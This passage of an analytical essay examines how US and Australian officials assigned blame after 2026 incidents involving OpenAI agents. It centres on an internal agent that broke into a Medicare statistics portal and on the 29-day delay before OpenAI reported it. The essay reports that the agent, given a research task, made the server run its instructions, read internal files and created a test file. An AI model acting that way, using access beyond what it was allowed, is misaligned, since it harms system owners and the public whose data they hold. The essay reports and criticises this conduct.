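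An investigation holds a company to account if it tries to find out what the company did and lets the company answer, but it becomes scapegoating if it mainly draws attention away from what the government failed to do. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, so questioning OpenAI about it isn't scapegoating in the crude sense of accusing someone who had no part in the harm. It could still draw attention away from the government if no one also examines the officials who left the testing of such agents to the companies.

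The FTC's investigation looks more like accountability. It covers the whole industry, and the agency can compel companies to hand over documents. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, in which case the FTC did not start it in response to public anger about that incident. One reason for doubt is that Ferguson, who leads the FTC, also sits on a force that is working with the same companies to make the president's accord a success. The FTC is also unlikely to investigate whether the White House should have acted sooner.

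In his investigation, Hawley can question companies and officials in public, but as a senator he can't fine anyone. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so its members have an obvious interest in blaming OpenAI. Hawley is less open to suspicion of this than many of his colleagues, because in 2025 he proposed a bill that would have required developers to submit their most advanced systems for federal testing.

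The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Prosecuting criminals who use AI is useful, but it does little about the incidents that prompted the concern. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

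Officials also attacked people who warned about AI. Trump singled out Anthropic in September and said his administration had already stopped it "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Global News notes that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Basu writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump had made the debate about AI safety starkly personal.

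Trump denied that there was a harm, which is closer to what Hood calls winning the argument. He didn't blame Amodei for one, so this isn't scapegoating as defined here. He also asked a fair question, which was when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. People who warn about a product while selling it may be hoping for rules that hurt their smaller competitors more. But that motive wouldn't make the warning false, and Trump did not answer Amodei's specific claim about a swarm of agents.

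Sacks came closer to shifting responsibility. He backed the idea of a slowdown but wrote that the company leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Any one company can slow down without permission, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training without asking the government. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, and rivals that agree to slow down together may have to defend the agreement in court. Only a government can remove both obstacles, so it can't leave the whole decision to the companies and then blame them for racing.

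### The administration's case

Trump and his officials gave much the same reason all year, that America must stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September. Clayton argued that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that coming first would make them easier to deal with. He responded to calls for a pause by saying that other countries would continue. Vance preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

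This is a serious argument. Nolan describes the Chinese open-weight models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier, and an American pause would not bind their developers. Voluntary agreements are also quick. The White House got six rival companies to sign an accord while the FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing, and it announced talks with China on AI incidents in the same month.

Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long pause than against light duties, such as reporting an escaped agent within a few days. California has required such reports since January, and the companies there still build many of the world's best models. Competition also doesn't explain why federal law should leave the accord's audits optional, since the companies say they will carry them out "regardless of whether this is required". Trump also argued that law enforcement can deal with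 people who misuse AI, which may be true but doesn't address the damage an agent does on its own.

Conviction and lobbying seem to explain the White House's response better than fear of blame does. Trump revoked Biden's order 15 months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so his dislike of regulation can't have been a response to the warnings of 2026. The reported pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks explains the delay in May. Trump's stated reason also stayed the same, unlike the British government's.

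Fear of blame is most plausible as an explanation for the White House's actions in the two weeks between the "hoax" posts and the accord. The danger had not obviously changed in that time, but calls for regulation had grown louder and the midterm elections were five weeks away. But if the accord had been meant only to please voters, the White House could have let it lapse after losing the elections. Instead, a month later, it was setting deadlines for the companies.

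## Australia after an AI agent entered a Medicare portal

Australia was also relying on voluntary measures when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. The harm was small, but it had already happened, and ministers were responsible for the public body affected, so they had to explain who was to blame.

### From mandatory guardrails to a plan without them

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The guardrails would also have applied to the most capable general-purpose models. The government published a voluntary standard at the same time and added voluntary guidance in 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that Australia had these voluntary measures instead of a comprehensive AI act.

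In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until a review had shown where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan, which Husic's successor Tim Ayres released that December, dropped the separate guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws. The government said it was monitoring AI and would "respond to challenges as they arise", as quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. It also pledged A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute.

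So the government was paying for some evidence, but "as they arise" sets no date or clear trigger. Another weakness was that the government could respond only to problems it heard about. OpenAI and Anthropic later told parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and decided to legislate on AI before he knew about the breach. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that in July 2026 he promised national AI standards, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027. But the July plans were largely about data centres' use of energy and water, protection for workers, artists and consumers, and other matters besides frontier safety. The government did not announce binding safety duties for frontier developers until November.

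### Ninety-seven days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the fullest account of the breach. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, gave to parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

OpenAI had told an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it tried a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public page. It then read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

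| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It sent its email to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on a Friday afternoon, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday.

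In November Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that AI had cut the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report copied by the news aggregator HeadTopics. If he is right, checking that inbox once a day is too slow.

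### Who was responsible for what

OpenAI was responsible for the agent and for the 29 days between recording the breach and reporting it. But it reported a second unauthorized access, in New South Wales, to the state government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI also had an earlier chance to mention the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then, though it isn't clear whether Altman knew.

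Services Australia was responsible for the portal, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes as a dated legacy system. The agency did not notice the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. It had received warnings about its security in general. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office examined how the agency managed cyber incidents and rated its arrangements only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to ten recommendations.

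Before the breach, the Home Affairs department had also sent government bodies a mandatory advisory about frontier AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory told them to fix neglected security basics because AI was making attackers faster. Accompanying guidance told them to deal with old systems. Neither the audit nor the advisory is known to have mentioned this portal, so they don't show that anyone ignored a warning about this flaw.

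Ministers were responsible for the lack of a reporting duty. Such a duty would not have stopped the agent, but it could have shortened the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 48 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have heard about it by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did. The flaw was still there in September, so someone malicious could have used it in those weeks.

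Husic's guardrails would probably not have made much difference. They did not focus on reporting incidents to the government, and they might not have covered an internal model that OpenAI had not released. The ministers are therefore responsible for a gap that delayed the response, but they are less responsible than OpenAI. Lizzie O'Shea of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch nevertheless thought the incident showed that technology companies need basic rules, according to *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), an Indonesian news report.

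### Who blamed whom

Hood describes a sequence in which people under attack first deny that there is a problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and finally admit responsibility.

OpenAI acknowledged a problem from the start. Its email called the matter a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but made the company sound like an outsider helpfully reporting a flaw. After Albanese made the breach public, a spokesperson said that the models "took actions we did not intend". MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reports that Altman acknowledged "issues with protocols" to Albanese. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough. He also supported compulsory disclosure, which was probably an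 easy concession because the government was already preparing a law.

Albanese acknowledged the problem. He called the breach unacceptable, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it, and said there would "obviously be legal consequences". He also said its direct effects were minor. These claims can all be true, but they also suit a government because they make the harm look small and the company look responsible.

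Ministers roughly reversed Hood's sequence on the portal's security. In September Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, which amounted to admitting that the old one was inadequate. But in November, after the government finished its review, Marles said the report showed "we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now".

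The government published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security. The report may well contain details that would help an attacker, but outsiders can't check whether it supports Marles without seeing it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that several government websites were taken offline in October for urgent repairs, after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Burke did not mention this when he spoke beside Marles about keeping systems up to date.

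On the missing reporting duty, Albanese said the law had to get ahead of a fast-changing world and in some cases catch up with it. He admitted the problem but attributed it to the speed of technology, and did not mention his government's decision to drop the mandatory guardrails.

### The rules announced in November

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

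- keep models secure during development and deployment,
- identify and manage serious risks,
- allow independent evaluations,
- notify the government of incidents rapidly,
- publish safety and security frameworks,
- and respond to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models.

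The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. OpenAI will probably face no punishment. According to the report on HeadTopics, the agent broke no existing law, while Arab48, citing the Associated Press, calls the legal position unclear. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This reason is odd because the government was the victim and could have reported it. Ministers may have thought a prosecution would fail, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. If so, Albanese was too quick to promise legal consequences.

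After the breach, the assistant minister Andrew Charlton said he wanted to introduce bills before the end of 2026, earlier than first planned, and pass them early the next year, according to Infobae. By November the government was again planning to legislate in 2027. It had not set a start date for the duties or a threshold for deciding which companies they would cover, and there was still no bill at the beginning of December. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that the parliamentary committee on AI was still publishing submissions in late November.

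This delay is weak evidence of stalling. A few months is not long to draft a law that creates a regulator, and the government has publicly promised a duty that it could be blamed for failing to introduce. If the bill appears in early 2027 without a deadline for reporting incidents, there will be more reason to suspect stalling.

### When a company at fault becomes a scapegoat

As with the American investigations of OpenAI, blaming a company that really is at fault becomes scapegoating when it displaces the government's own share of the blame. Suppose a burglar enters a block of flats through a door whose lock the landlord never repaired. The landlord can fairly blame the burglar, but makes him a scapegoat if he uses that blame to stop the tenants asking about the lock.

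Ministers' loud criticism of OpenAI doesn't by itself show that they shifted blame away from the government, because people can be very angry with the company and still hold the government responsible for its part. An experiment like the one about street repairs could test whether people blame ministers less after reading their criticism of OpenAI. Without such a study, one can at least ask whether ministers also answered for the government's part.

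| Failure | What ministers acknowledged | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and late notice | Everything | Proposed duties and penalties |
| The portal's security | The failure to detect the breach, though they later praised the government's defences | Asked for the data to be moved; reviewed the system but withheld the full report |
| No duty to report | That the law had to catch up | Promised a duty, without explaining their earlier choice |

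By this standard, most of the criticism of OpenAI counts as accountability. The company did what ministers accused it of, has admitted it, and had a chance to answer in parliament.

The record on the portal is mixed. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on the day of the announcement, covered AI companies' duties and also the government's own networks and procedures. A government that only wanted a scapegoat would have left those networks and procedures out. But the department carried out the review with several of the bodies involved, including Services Australia. By contrast, a judge led the BSE inquiry, which published its evidence. Marles came closest to scapegoating when he used an unpublished report, partly written by the agencies under review, to tell the public that the government's defences were very good.

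Ministers also didn't mention their own part in the lack of a reporting duty. They could reasonably have said that the Productivity Commission had advised them to look for gaps in the law before adding to it, but that would have meant admitting that the breach had revealed a gap. Promising a new duty fixes the problem for next time, while letting ministers present themselves as having acted without acknowledging that they had waited.

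The emails and text messages show that government staff feared OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. They may have been worried about blame, since whoever speaks first gets to describe what happened. But there was also a good security reason to control the timing, because announcing a flaw before repairing it invites other people to exploit it.
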